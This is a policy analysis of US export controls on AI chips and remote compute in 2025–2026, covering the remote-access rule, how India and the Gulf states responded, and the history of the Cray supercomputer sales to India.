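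The program works through consortia, groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a complete package. *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), from the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion arm, requires each package to include chips and other hardware, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. An American company must lead the consortium. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, which could be difficult for servers built around chips made in Taiwan, but a proposal that falls short can still succeed. Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners.

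A consortium that wins designation gets help from US diplomats, referrals for government financing and priority when BIS reviews its license applications. But the International Trade Administration states that designation does not guarantee an export license. The program's value to a buyer depends on where the buyer is. In 2025 and most of 2026, an Indian company needed no license for AI chips, so a faster review would not have helped it, though it might have saved a Saudi company some months.

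In exceptional cases, the rules allow a foreign "national champion" to supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country. An Indian AI developer, for example, could supply the models in a package for India, but a package for Kenya would have to use American models. Consortia have a stronger case if the buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A government with a Chinese offer is therefore likely to get more attention than one that has already decided to buy American.

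Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). This number is better evidence of what American companies want to sell than of what foreign governments want to buy, since a consortium did not have to name any customers.

The administration made a parallel offer to governments through Pax Silica, a US-led group founded in December 2025 whose members pledge to cooperate on supply chains for AI and chips. India joined later. Membership does not exempt a state from US export controls. Singapore was a founding member, but BIS required licenses for its chips eleven months later.

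### China's terms ease first

The next rule change benefited China. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some AI chips going from the United States to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of an H100, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with faster memory, meets both conditions, but the more powerful Blackwell chips do not.

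To give American buyers priority, BIS requires the seller to certify that exports to China will not delay any US order or take up factory capacity that US customers need. The seller's total shipments of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. The Chinese buyer must screen its own cloud customers, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

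This relaxation did not extend to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS kept the presumption of denial for buyers outside the D:5 countries and Macau whose parent company is based in one of them. A Chinese company might therefore get a license to install H200s in Shanghai but should expect a refusal for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur. This policy also weakens the argument that the license requirement for such subsidiaries lapsed in May 2025, since BIS would have had no reason to keep a presumption of denial for licenses that were no longer required.

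The rule makes it harder for BIS to defend its controls on sales of this class of chip to third states. BIS had justified those controls mainly by the danger that chips would reach China, and it was now prepared to license some of the same chips for direct sale there. It could answer that licensed sales are subject to a cap, a laboratory test and a list of users, all of which smuggled H200s avoid. The original reasoning holds for Blackwell chips, which Chinese buyers still could not expect to get legally.

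### The worldwide rule that never appeared

Six weeks later, on February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft, "AI Action Plan Implementation," that would have brought back worldwide licensing. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed US permission for almost all exports of AI chips. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that, for exports of 200,000 chips or more, the department considered asking the buyer's government for investment in American data centers or security guarantees.

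The draft had no tiers, and 200,000 chips is four times the country limit in the diffusion rule. But close allies such as Japan and Germany, which the Biden administration had largely exempted, would also have needed permission. The department promised on social media not to repeat Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". However, people who had seen the draft told Freifeld that it also looked quite burdensome.

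The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. A former official suggested to Freifeld that the administration was divided over how to spread American AI abroad while protecting national security. That is plausible, because the two aims conflict most directly in third states. Every chip sold to Malaysia, for example, strengthens the American position there but slightly raises the risk of diversion.

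### The November 2026 rule

The formal repeal came as part of a much larger rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once and the public comments afterward, in this case until January 19, 2027. The bureau disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Agencies do not usually announce that others wrote their rules, and the wording suggests that the decision came from above the Commerce Department.

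The rule removes the worldwide license requirement, the small-order exception and the controls on model weights, all dating from January 2025. It keeps one part of the diffusion rule, the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which still covers every destination according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without that product rule, a license requirement for a country such as Malaysia would not have reached chips made in Taiwan.

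BIS also restored the license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The worldwide requirement had replaced it in the regulations, so BIS had to write it back in once the worldwide requirement was gone. Exporters had continued to treat the narrower requirement as in force, so restoring it did not change practice for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

### Licenses for five more countries

The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need a license, because the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. This time BIS named countries instead of relying on its old weapons lists. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the rule came while US policymakers were looking into Megaspeed, a company with a reported $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which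 may have gone to China.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new license, as long as the seller reports the transaction. For example, Microsoft could bring 100,000 chips into a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian company building one there would have to apply. So would a British or Japanese company, although both would have been in the top tier under the diffusion rule.

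Compared with the diffusion rule, this is better for some Malaysian companies and worse for others. It no longer caps the computing power Malaysia can import, or the share of its compute that an American cloud company may put there. Landowners and power companies that serve American tenants therefore have good reason to prefer the new rule. A small Malaysian AI company does worse, because under the diffusion rule it could have bought up to 1,699 H100s a year without a license. Critics accused the Biden administration of favoring Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The same complaint would be more justified here, because the exemption depends only on a company's nationality and not on how well it guards its chips.

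The list can grow quickly because the Secretary of Commerce can add any country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

A less noticed part of the rule also affects chip designers. When a factory such as TSMC makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, it must presume that the chip is for AI in data centers unless it can show otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. A startup in Singapore that designs an advanced processor for another purpose may now find it harder to get the chip made.

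### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The other main part of the rule deals with remote access, the gap that BIS acknowledged in 2023. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by Wiley, another law firm, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that export controls did not cover cloud computing.

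The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still holds, as in its earlier opinions, that renting out chips is not an export, but it restricts chip shipments according to how the data center will use them. Anyone who ships AI chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center, in any country, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in the D:5 countries or Macau, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS calls this a logical extension of the existing controls, because companies that need a license to buy the chips should not be able to rent them in bulk instead.

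BIS defines significant compute as more than 12,000,000 TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or, by the conversion that Harithas used for the diffusion rule, about 200 of Nvidia's GB300s. That is roughly a tenth of the cluster that trained GPT-4. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is far too low to be aimed only at training the largest models. BIS is also worried about Chinese companies running models for cyberattacks, weapons design and disinformation, which takes much less compute than training them.

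The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which the operator has networked to share work as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta from the same operator, the operator exceeds the threshold only if the two sites are linked, because they then count as 900. Ten unlinked sites with 750 H100s each would give a Chinese customer 7,500 without a license, although it would have trouble training one large model across them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the compute for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

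The control also covers how chips are used after they are installed. Buyers in India do not need a license to purchase chips. But if a data center in Mumbai bought its chips for Indian customers and later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, the change of use counts as a transfer. The operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, saying they pose less of a threat. This lets Chinese internet companies keep part of their business abroad. The exemption will be hard to police, because customers can use the same chips to run a recommender system and then to train a language model, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not know which they are doing.

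BIS reviews applications for these data centers case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese subsidiary wants to own chips in a third state. A Chinese company in Malaysia therefore still has a better chance of renting compute than of buying chips.

### The deadline and the threats

Data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline may face restrictions on future exports. Applying by then is not enough, so they depend on how quickly BIS processes what could be a long queue of applications. The official text applies the 90 days to data centers, although Johnson describes them as a grace period for pending chip sales. Morrison Foerster mentions a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments that were already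 on their way when the rule took effect.

The rule also contains claims about whether past arrangements that let Chinese companies use foreign data centers remotely were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. The data center operators seem to have a good defense, since they could cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014.

BIS addressed governments as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider several penalties for them:

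- restrictions on their exports to the United States;
- new license requirements for AI chips;
- a lower status in the US export control system;
- blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved.

BIS did not define tolerance or explain how it would judge a government that wanted to stop evasion but lacked enough inspectors. The threat of a lower status matters most to states that have a good one. It therefore matters more to India, which could lose its place in A:5 over the conduct of a few data centers, than to Pakistan, which has no comparable status.

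Congress may give BIS stronger legal authority over rented computing power. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* in the trade publication DIGITIMES. The bill would bring remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network, under export control law, so BIS would no longer have to regulate it through controls on chip shipments. It would not determine which countries need a license to buy chips.

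### Six states under three regimes

The table below shows how the rules apply to a local company with no Chinese parent that wants to buy H100s for use in its own country. It uses the Country Groups as BIS listed them in November 2024, updated for the UAE's removal from D:3 and D:4 on July 10, 2026. BIS tied the restored requirement to D:1, D:4 and D:5, so it appears to no longer apply to the UAE. Malaysia and Singapore came under a requirement of their own at about the same time. The control on renting to Chinese companies applies in all six states.

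| State | Diffusion rule (issued January 2025, never enforced) | May 13, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Country limit of 49,901 H100s | No license | No license |
| Pakistan | Same limit | License, through D:4 | License, through D:4 |
| UAE | Same limit | License, through D:4, until July 10, 2026; apparently none after that | Apparently no license |
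| Saudi Arabia | Same limit | License, through D:4 | License, through D:4 |
| Malaysia | Same limit | No license | License, because the rule names it |
| Singapore | Same limit | No license | License, because the rule names it |

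## How did India respond to US limits on AI chips?

The US announced a limit on India's purchases of AI chips in January 2025 but dropped it in May without enforcing it. In between, Indian officials, companies and think tanks argued about how much harm it would do. India had a similar but much longer dispute with the US in the 1980s, when it tried to buy American supercomputers.

### The Cray negotiations

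India wanted supercomputers mainly to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours. Slower machines took more than 150 hours, so over half of the forecast period would have passed before the forecast was ready. But a supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. The Soviet Union was India's main arms supplier, and India's rival Pakistan was an American ally.

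The US had controlled such sales since 1984 under an informal system. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes guidelines and negotiations between the manufacturers and a working group led by the Commerce Department. Japan, the main competitor, had a similar system. India showed some interest in a Japanese machine, but in November 1986 the US and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing for the sale.

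American and Indian negotiators were deadlocked over safeguards for about a year. The US wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, and India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. The US had reportedly given up both demands by December 1986. They also disagreed about which model India could have. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, said India would not pull old technology out of the American "garbage pit."

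In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was due in Washington, India settled for a less powerful supercomputer than it had requested. It had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24, but the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that it would get the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million. NCMRWF, the Indian weather center that received the machine, inaugurated it in March 1989, more than three years after the talks began.

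A second sale failed. Around 1990 Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and the administration of George H. W. Bush spent two years arguing about how to keep it out of weapons work. Auerbach (1993) reports in the Washington Post article *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that India gave up waiting in December 1992. The technology was by then 11 years old, so Cray could not find another buyer and used the machine's insides to test spare parts.

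Cray had argued that the safeguards on the first machine worked, and the evidence supports this. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that the weather center's computer was under direct American security until 1994. According to Geospatial World, a US-appointed gatekeeper monitored who came in and what they were processing, which in effect ruled out using the computer for the Indian space agency's radar images. The Indian press complained in 1992 that engineers could not get in to do urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles. The safeguards were meant to keep such people out, so the complaint supported Cray's argument.

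### PARAM

In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build its own supercomputer, PARAM. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that this took less than three years, 300 person-years of work and 370 million rupees, when a single advanced Cray cost up to 300 million. C-DAC's engineers linked up to 256 small, readily available computers so that they could work on different parts of a problem at the same time.

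By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though still far behind the best Crays. It cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. India could also use it in its nuclear program without anyone's permission.

Both sides in Washington thought India's machine proved them right. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray, told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. Gary Milhollin, who ran a nonproliferation think tank, answered that the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

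The timing complicates Kjaer's story a little. C-DAC started work after Washington had approved the first Cray and four years before the second order collapsed, so the collapse can't have prompted PARAM. Auerbach attributes the decision to India's general weariness with licensing battles. PARAM then made it much easier for India to give up the Bangalore order. The controls deprived Indian scientists of fast machines for several years, and they gave India a reason to pay for an alternative that no foreign government could supervise.

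The alternative was never fully Indian. Computerworld reports that later PARAMs ran on processors from the American companies Sun and IBM. In 2018 India's two fastest supercomputers were both Crays, according to Feldman (2018), and one of them was at the same weather center. PARAM Siddhi-AI, a recent machine in the series, contains 336 Nvidia A100 chips.

C-DAC could build a restricted computer from unrestricted parts. Doing the same with AI chips would be much harder, because the chips themselves need a license and BIS's density test also covers some of the weaker substitutes.

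### Explanations for India's place in the middle tier

India had been in "Tier 3" of the American supercomputer controls in the early 2000s. In January 2025, BIS placed it in the middle tier for AI chips without explaining why. Most outside analysts pointed to Russia. In *Why did US exclude India from unrestricted access to AI chips?*, Seth's report for Voice of America, Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University said India's relationship with Moscow kept it out of a "super safe category." Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, mentioned reports that a few Indian companies had aided Russia's war in Ukraine. He also cited a perception that India controlled sensitive technology less well than the top-tier countries did.

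The middle tier was the default, so the worry about re-exports to Russia, though reasonable, explains little about why India was in it. That worry may explain why BIS did not make an exception for India. But the US had moved India into A:5, its column for trusted partners, in 2018, when India was already a large buyer of Russian arms. The middle tier also included Poland, which is not considered close to Moscow.

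Indian critics objected to the rule as a whole. ORF America, the US affiliate of an Indian think tank, wrote that the rule reflected "an excess of fear and unchecked paranoia." It cited India's inclusion among the restricted countries as evidence against the claim that these countries were poorly aligned with the United States.

Others expected the problem to be temporary. Richard Rossow of CSIS thought India would be on the short list for exemptions from the standard limit. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had visited New Delhi the week before the announcement, and Jones would have been "very surprised" if Sullivan had not warned his hosts.

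### Would the limit have held India back?

The limit was 49,901 H100-equivalents for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Some Indian reports overstated it. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* and India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* both called it annual, which would have allowed about 150,000 over three years. Hsiao, in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, gave a middle-tier country's limit as 320,000, which was the limit for one approved company. Sahu and Rao (2025) correctly stressed that the limit was cumulative, not annual, in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, an analysis for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore.

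Indian officials measure demand in graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. The government's main program, the IndiaAI Mission, dates from March 2024 and at first sought 10,000 GPUs. It invites cloud companies to rent out their chips at rates it has approved, rather than buying chips itself. Those rates averaged about 116 rupees an hour in early 2025. On January 31 of that year, Digital India's *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) announced that more than 18,000 GPUs were available.

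Most of the GPUs the companies offered were already in India. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a written answer to parliament, listed 18,693 GPUs on offer, of which 14,461 were "already installed." Chips shipped before 2025 did not count toward the US limit, so the companies would have needed to import only 4,232 more.

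The table compares several measures of Indian demand with the limit, counting every GPU as one H100. The last row is based on an assumed power draw of about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the servers, network and cooling.

| Measure of demand | GPUs | Compared with the limit of 49,901 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's first target | 10,000 | 20 percent |
| Offers to the government program, February 2025 | 18,693 | 37 percent |
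| Part of those offers not yet installed | 4,232 | 8 percent |
| All compute in India, industry estimate, January 2025 | 25,000 | 50 percent |
| Government program, end of May 2025 | More than 34,000 | 68 percent |
| One data center of 1 gigawatt | About 670,000 | 13 times the limit |

The limit was higher than the government's own program needed. Mathew (2025) concluded in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, a summary of a Financial Express article, that the limit would not affect India because the government was planning for only 10,000 GPUs. The program's budget was also too small to reach the limit. The government had set aside about 40 percent of the mission's $1.25 billion for computing infrastructure, or $500 million over five years. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of around $1 billion for 13,000 GB300s, that would have bought roughly half the chips the limit allowed.

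Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* went further, arguing that India could have had all the chips it wanted for the next few years. The industry view was close to the opposite. In *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) report that an executive at an American chip company predicted India would soon pass the limit. The executive's reasons were that buyers wanted next-generation chips, of which only about 17,000 would fit under the limit, and that the rule's 7 percent ceiling could restrict the American cloud companies' plans for India.

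The executive had chips to sell, and the first reason is weaker than it sounds because BIS set the limit in computing power rather than number of chips. But demand was growing quickly. The government program had passed 34,000 GPUs by May 30, 2025, according to Digital India's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). At most, if every GPU beyond the 14,461 already installed had been a new import, the program would have used almost two fifths of the three-year limit in five months.

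Private demand was growing too. Piyush Somani, who runs an Indian cloud company, told India Business & Trade that Indian demand for AI computing had grown more than fivefold in 18 months. Another fivefold rise from the 25,000 GPUs that industry sources counted in January 2025 would have brought India to 125,000 by mid-2026, an increase of 100,000, or twice the limit. Somani's company stood to benefit from a high estimate, and demand doesn't always lead to purchases, but even half that growth would have used up the limit.

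Reliance Industries, the conglomerate controlled by Mukesh Ambani, was working with Nvidia on one of the largest planned data centers, a 1-gigawatt site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Filling it with H100s would have taken 13 times the country limit. Reliance would have had to become a national validated end user, and even the 320,000 H100s allowed under that status in 2027 would have filled less than half of the site. A company that large could probably have met BIS's security conditions. Smaller data center operators would have struggled with them, as Sahu and Rao point out, and with the requirement to cut ties with Chinese suppliers.

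Takshashila and the executive were counting different buyers. Takshashila was right about the government program, and the executive was probably right about the country as a whole by 2026 or 2027. A limit that leaves plenty of room for a ministry can still restrict a conglomerate, and India's AI plans increasingly depended on private money.

Takshashila also worried that foreign companies with large engineering offices in India would move advanced work to top-tier countries rather than risk being refused chips once India reached its country limit. This could happen even if India never ran out of chips. The worry was reasonable, because companies decide where to put such offices years before they need the chips.

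US limits were only one of the obstacles. India itself charged import duties of 20 to 28 percent on servers with AI chips. An industry association blamed the duties for making rented GPUs nearly 40 percent more expensive than in Singapore or the UAE (Aryan 2026, *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure*). Participants at a Carnegie India meeting in April 2025 also complained about unreliable power, slow approvals and telecom licensing.

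### What the government did in 2025

The Indian government reacted calmly in public. The electronics ministry analyzed the rule and shared its concerns with the office of Ajit Doval, the national security adviser. An official quoted by Outlook Business said the rule was "not an immediate crisis" and that India would raise it through iCET, a US–India partnership on emerging technology set up in 2023. On February 7, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave parliament several pages on AI hardware that did not mention the rule.

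In January, days after BIS issued the rule, Indian minister Vaishnaw told an interviewer at Davos that India might develop its own GPU within three to five years, Storyboard18 reported. In early February, he told a conference that India would start with an open-source or licensed chip design and build on it, according to Daily Excelsior's *India may get own GPU in 3-5 years* (2025). The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, described the aim as "reducing reliance on imported technology."

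It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the US limits. The strongest evidence comes from an official at C-DAC, the organization that built PARAM. Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch* quotes the official calling an order by President Biden "a wake-up call" and reports that C-DAC had been committed to an Indian GPU ever since. The magazine describes the order as a warning that the US might restrict chip exports in a conflict, which fits the diffusion rule only loosely. India already wanted to depend less on foreign computers in 2015, when it gave that as a purpose of its National Supercomputing Mission, seven years before the first AI chip controls. The American rule probably made this goal more urgent and easier to fund.

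US export law could still apply to an Indian GPU. C-DAC is aiming for a 2-nanometer chip, which only a few factories could make, all with American equipment. The foreign direct product rule would therefore cover the chip if it was powerful enough. The Takshashila Institution thought it highly unlikely that India could quickly develop the necessary abilities on its own, given its dependence on foreign software and machinery. The government seems to accept some of this. Vaishnaw later discussed plans for a "sovereign" GPU with Nvidia, as Outlook Business' *Vaishnaw Discusses Manufacturing of Sovereign, High-End GPUs in India With Nvidia Officials* reported, although Nvidia is the supplier India most wants to rely on less.

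### The TRUST initiative

India's more direct response was diplomatic. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met President Trump at the White House on February 13, 2025, a month after BIS issued the rule, and they launched the TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) initiative. Their joint statement promised a "roadmap" for building American-origin AI infrastructure in India, covering market access, financing and power supply. That promise was hard to reconcile with a limit on the chips the infrastructure would need.

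Indian participants made this argument on April 10, when Carnegie India brought officials from both countries together with companies, lawyers and researchers. Chaudhuri and Mohanty report that participants generally agreed with the rule's purpose of stopping smuggling and keeping the training of advanced models out of hostile countries. But they wanted Washington to base each country's limit on its population, use of AI and friendliness to the United States. India would do very well under all three criteria.

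Some American analysts also wanted better terms for India. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended replacing the rule with one that kept a system of tiers but treated India, Israel and Poland more favorably.

BIS dropped the rule in May without adopting either proposal. Like India, it objected to "second-tier status", but Nvidia, Microsoft and several European governments had also opposed the rule, and there is no good evidence that India's lobbying led BIS to drop it. TRUST was still the clearest case of India responding specifically to the chip limits. India sought a better position in the American system and did not threaten to leave it.

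Indian cloud companies welcomed the repeal. The Takshashila Institution called it good for India's strategic autonomy, meaning its freedom to act without another power's consent, and suggested that the government could now reconsider its emphasis on publicly procured GPUs. It was more worried about the Chip Security Act, a bill proposed in Congress that would require AI chips to report their location. Takshashila objected that this would raise costs and enable surveillance even in countries on good terms with Washington. The requirement would affect Indian buyers whatever their tier, so an exemption from licensing would not have spared them from it.

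### Chips in a trade deal, February 2026

The next steps followed a bad year for US-India relations. Washington had put a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods, then added another 25 percent because India was buying Russian oil. Trump's claims about his part in ending the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 had also caused resentment in New Delhi.

On February 7, 2026, India and the United States announced a framework for an interim trade agreement, promising to trade many more GPUs and other data center goods. The promise did not relax any American control, since Indian companies already needed no license. India made the concrete concession on technology, agreeing to end import licensing procedures that delayed or limited purchases of American computer and telecom equipment. *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) reports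 that Trump cut the basic tariff to 18 percent and removed the oil penalty, saying that Modi had agreed to stop buying Russian crude. Export controls had little to do with the deal, and GPUs suited it because they are expensive, American and in demand.

India was also trying to attract data centers for its own reasons. Its 2026–27 budget offered foreign companies a tax break on new data centers that runs to 2047. Google had announced a $15 billion investment over five years, including a 1-gigawatt AI data center at Visakhapatnam. Under the diffusion rule, the site's chips would have counted toward Google's 7 percent ceiling for India. Google announced the investment five months after BIS dropped the ceiling, but the reporting does not connect the two.

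### India joins Pax Silica

India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, on February 20, 2026, the last day of an AI summit in New Delhi. It was not among the group's founders the previous December, and the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced in January that it would be invited. The two governments also made a bilateral agreement, the AI Opportunity Partnership.

The Indian foreign policy scholar C. Raja Mohan argues that this was an answer to the chip limits. In *India and the United States*, he writes that the middle tier had obstructed India's ability to train large models and that Trump was now reversing this by "effectively upgrading India." Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, also contrasts the rule that restricted India's access to chips with a declaration that offers trusted partners the full range of American AI technology.

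The agreements did less for India's access to chips than this suggests. BIS had dropped the limits for all countries nine months earlier, before they took effect, and Pax Silica members still had to follow US export controls. India may have gained some protection against being put in a middle tier again, but no one put that in writing. Other motives were at least as strong. Both governments wanted to repair relations after the tariff dispute, and India wanted to be less exposed to China's control of critical minerals. Bhandari adds that Indian commentators had worried about missing the chance to help shape the chip supply chain.

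Bhandari was also more cautious than Raja Mohan about where this would lead. He expected India to keep hedging against "any crippling dependence" on the United States and to restrict Chinese suppliers for its own reasons rather than at Washington's request. He also wanted assurances that the US would not arbitrarily withdraw technology once India had adopted it. Three months after he published this on March 3, Washington cut off foreign access to two American AI models.

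### The June 2026 directive and India's assurance

The June measure applied to AI models, not to chips. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), this included foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The official reason was national security, and the concern was apparently that the models could be used for cyberattacks.

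India's place in country group A:5 and its membership of Pax Silica did not protect its access to Anthropic's models. More chips would not have helped either, because Anthropic's customers use the models over a network and don't have their own copies. But an Indian company with its own H100s could have switched to a model with published weights. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states dependent on foreign AI arrange such fallbacks and negotiate guarantees of access.

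India asked for a guarantee later that month, at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the electronics ministry, said US officials had told the Indian delegation that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off." He added, "I think that was an assurance," in an interview with the South China Morning Post (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

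Krishnan's wording suggests that the assurance was not a firm commitment. It was apparently oral, and the public account of it comes from India. The phrase "once it is provided" leaves Washington free to withhold the next model, and Krishnan said that the Americans were considering a review of models before release. Of India's steps in 2026, this was the most direct response to a US export control, but also the least binding.

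### The case against alignment

The June directive was the best evidence yet for Indians who distrusted the partnership, but their argument predated it. In early 2025, *Computational Resource Control*, published by MP-IDSA, a think tank funded by India's defense ministry, had pointed out that a middle-tier country would have to align its policies with American export policy to get more compute. Sahu and Rao, who favored negotiating with Washington, warned that Indian companies that accepted the American conditions would find it costly to change suppliers later. A company that has already rebuilt a data center to satisfy BIS is also poorly placed to refuse further conditions.

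The opposition in parliament raised a related complaint. Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the Congress party, questioned the digital commitments in the February trade framework, as Daily Excelsior's *India-US interim pact in no way restricts India’s regulatory autonomy* reported. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, replied that India had preserved its autonomy in governing data. His reply did not address the possibility that a foreign government might switch off a service that Indian companies relied on.

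Some companies may already be preparing for that. Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* reports that Indian defense technology firms are writing software that can run on older or Indian-made chips, partly because they can't predict American licensing. The article does not name any of the firms, and the slow licensing queue it cites as the cause did not apply to ordinary Indian purchases of AI chips. Still, a company may want to avoid depending on American chips even when it can buy them freely, because the rule that allows this could change.

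Raja Mohan replies to the critics that no other partner can offer India as much compute or scientific research as the United States. That is correct on current evidence, and the critics have not shown how India could do without American technology in the next few years. Their criticism of the terms India accepted is stronger. India signed the trade framework and joined Pax Silica before it had even an oral promise of continued access, and it might have got a better promise by asking for one first.

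### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, India signed another Pax Silica document, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) reports that the declaration sets out a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and commits the signatories to protect them from theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the declaration as a response to competition with China, although Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes that the text does not name China.

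The declaration does little to address India's complaints about US controls, since it does not grant automatic access to controlled technology and leaves the practical work to future working groups. If anything, it moves India closer to helping enforce such controls, because a promise to prevent illicit transfers could mean checking what Indian data centers do with their chips and who rents them.

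Signing it did not protect countries from new American restrictions either. Four days later, the November 2026 rule imposed a license requirement on Singapore, which had signed the same text. India remained exempt, but its signature can't have been the reason.

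## How did the Gulf states respond?

In late 2023, the United States began requiring a license for AI chip sales to companies in the Gulf states. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia responded mainly by bargaining. They offered to invest in the United States, and the leading Emirati AI company gave up its Chinese suppliers. In return, they wanted far more chips than the diffusion rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-tier buyer.

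### Money, electricity and Chinese partners

AI data centers need capital and electricity, and the Gulf monarchies have plenty of both. Emirati investment in the United States totals more than $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register notice that later changed the UAE's export status. Gas and solar power are cheap in the region, and the UAE also runs four nuclear reactors. An American cloud company that would wait years for a grid connection at home could hope to build faster in Abu Dhabi.

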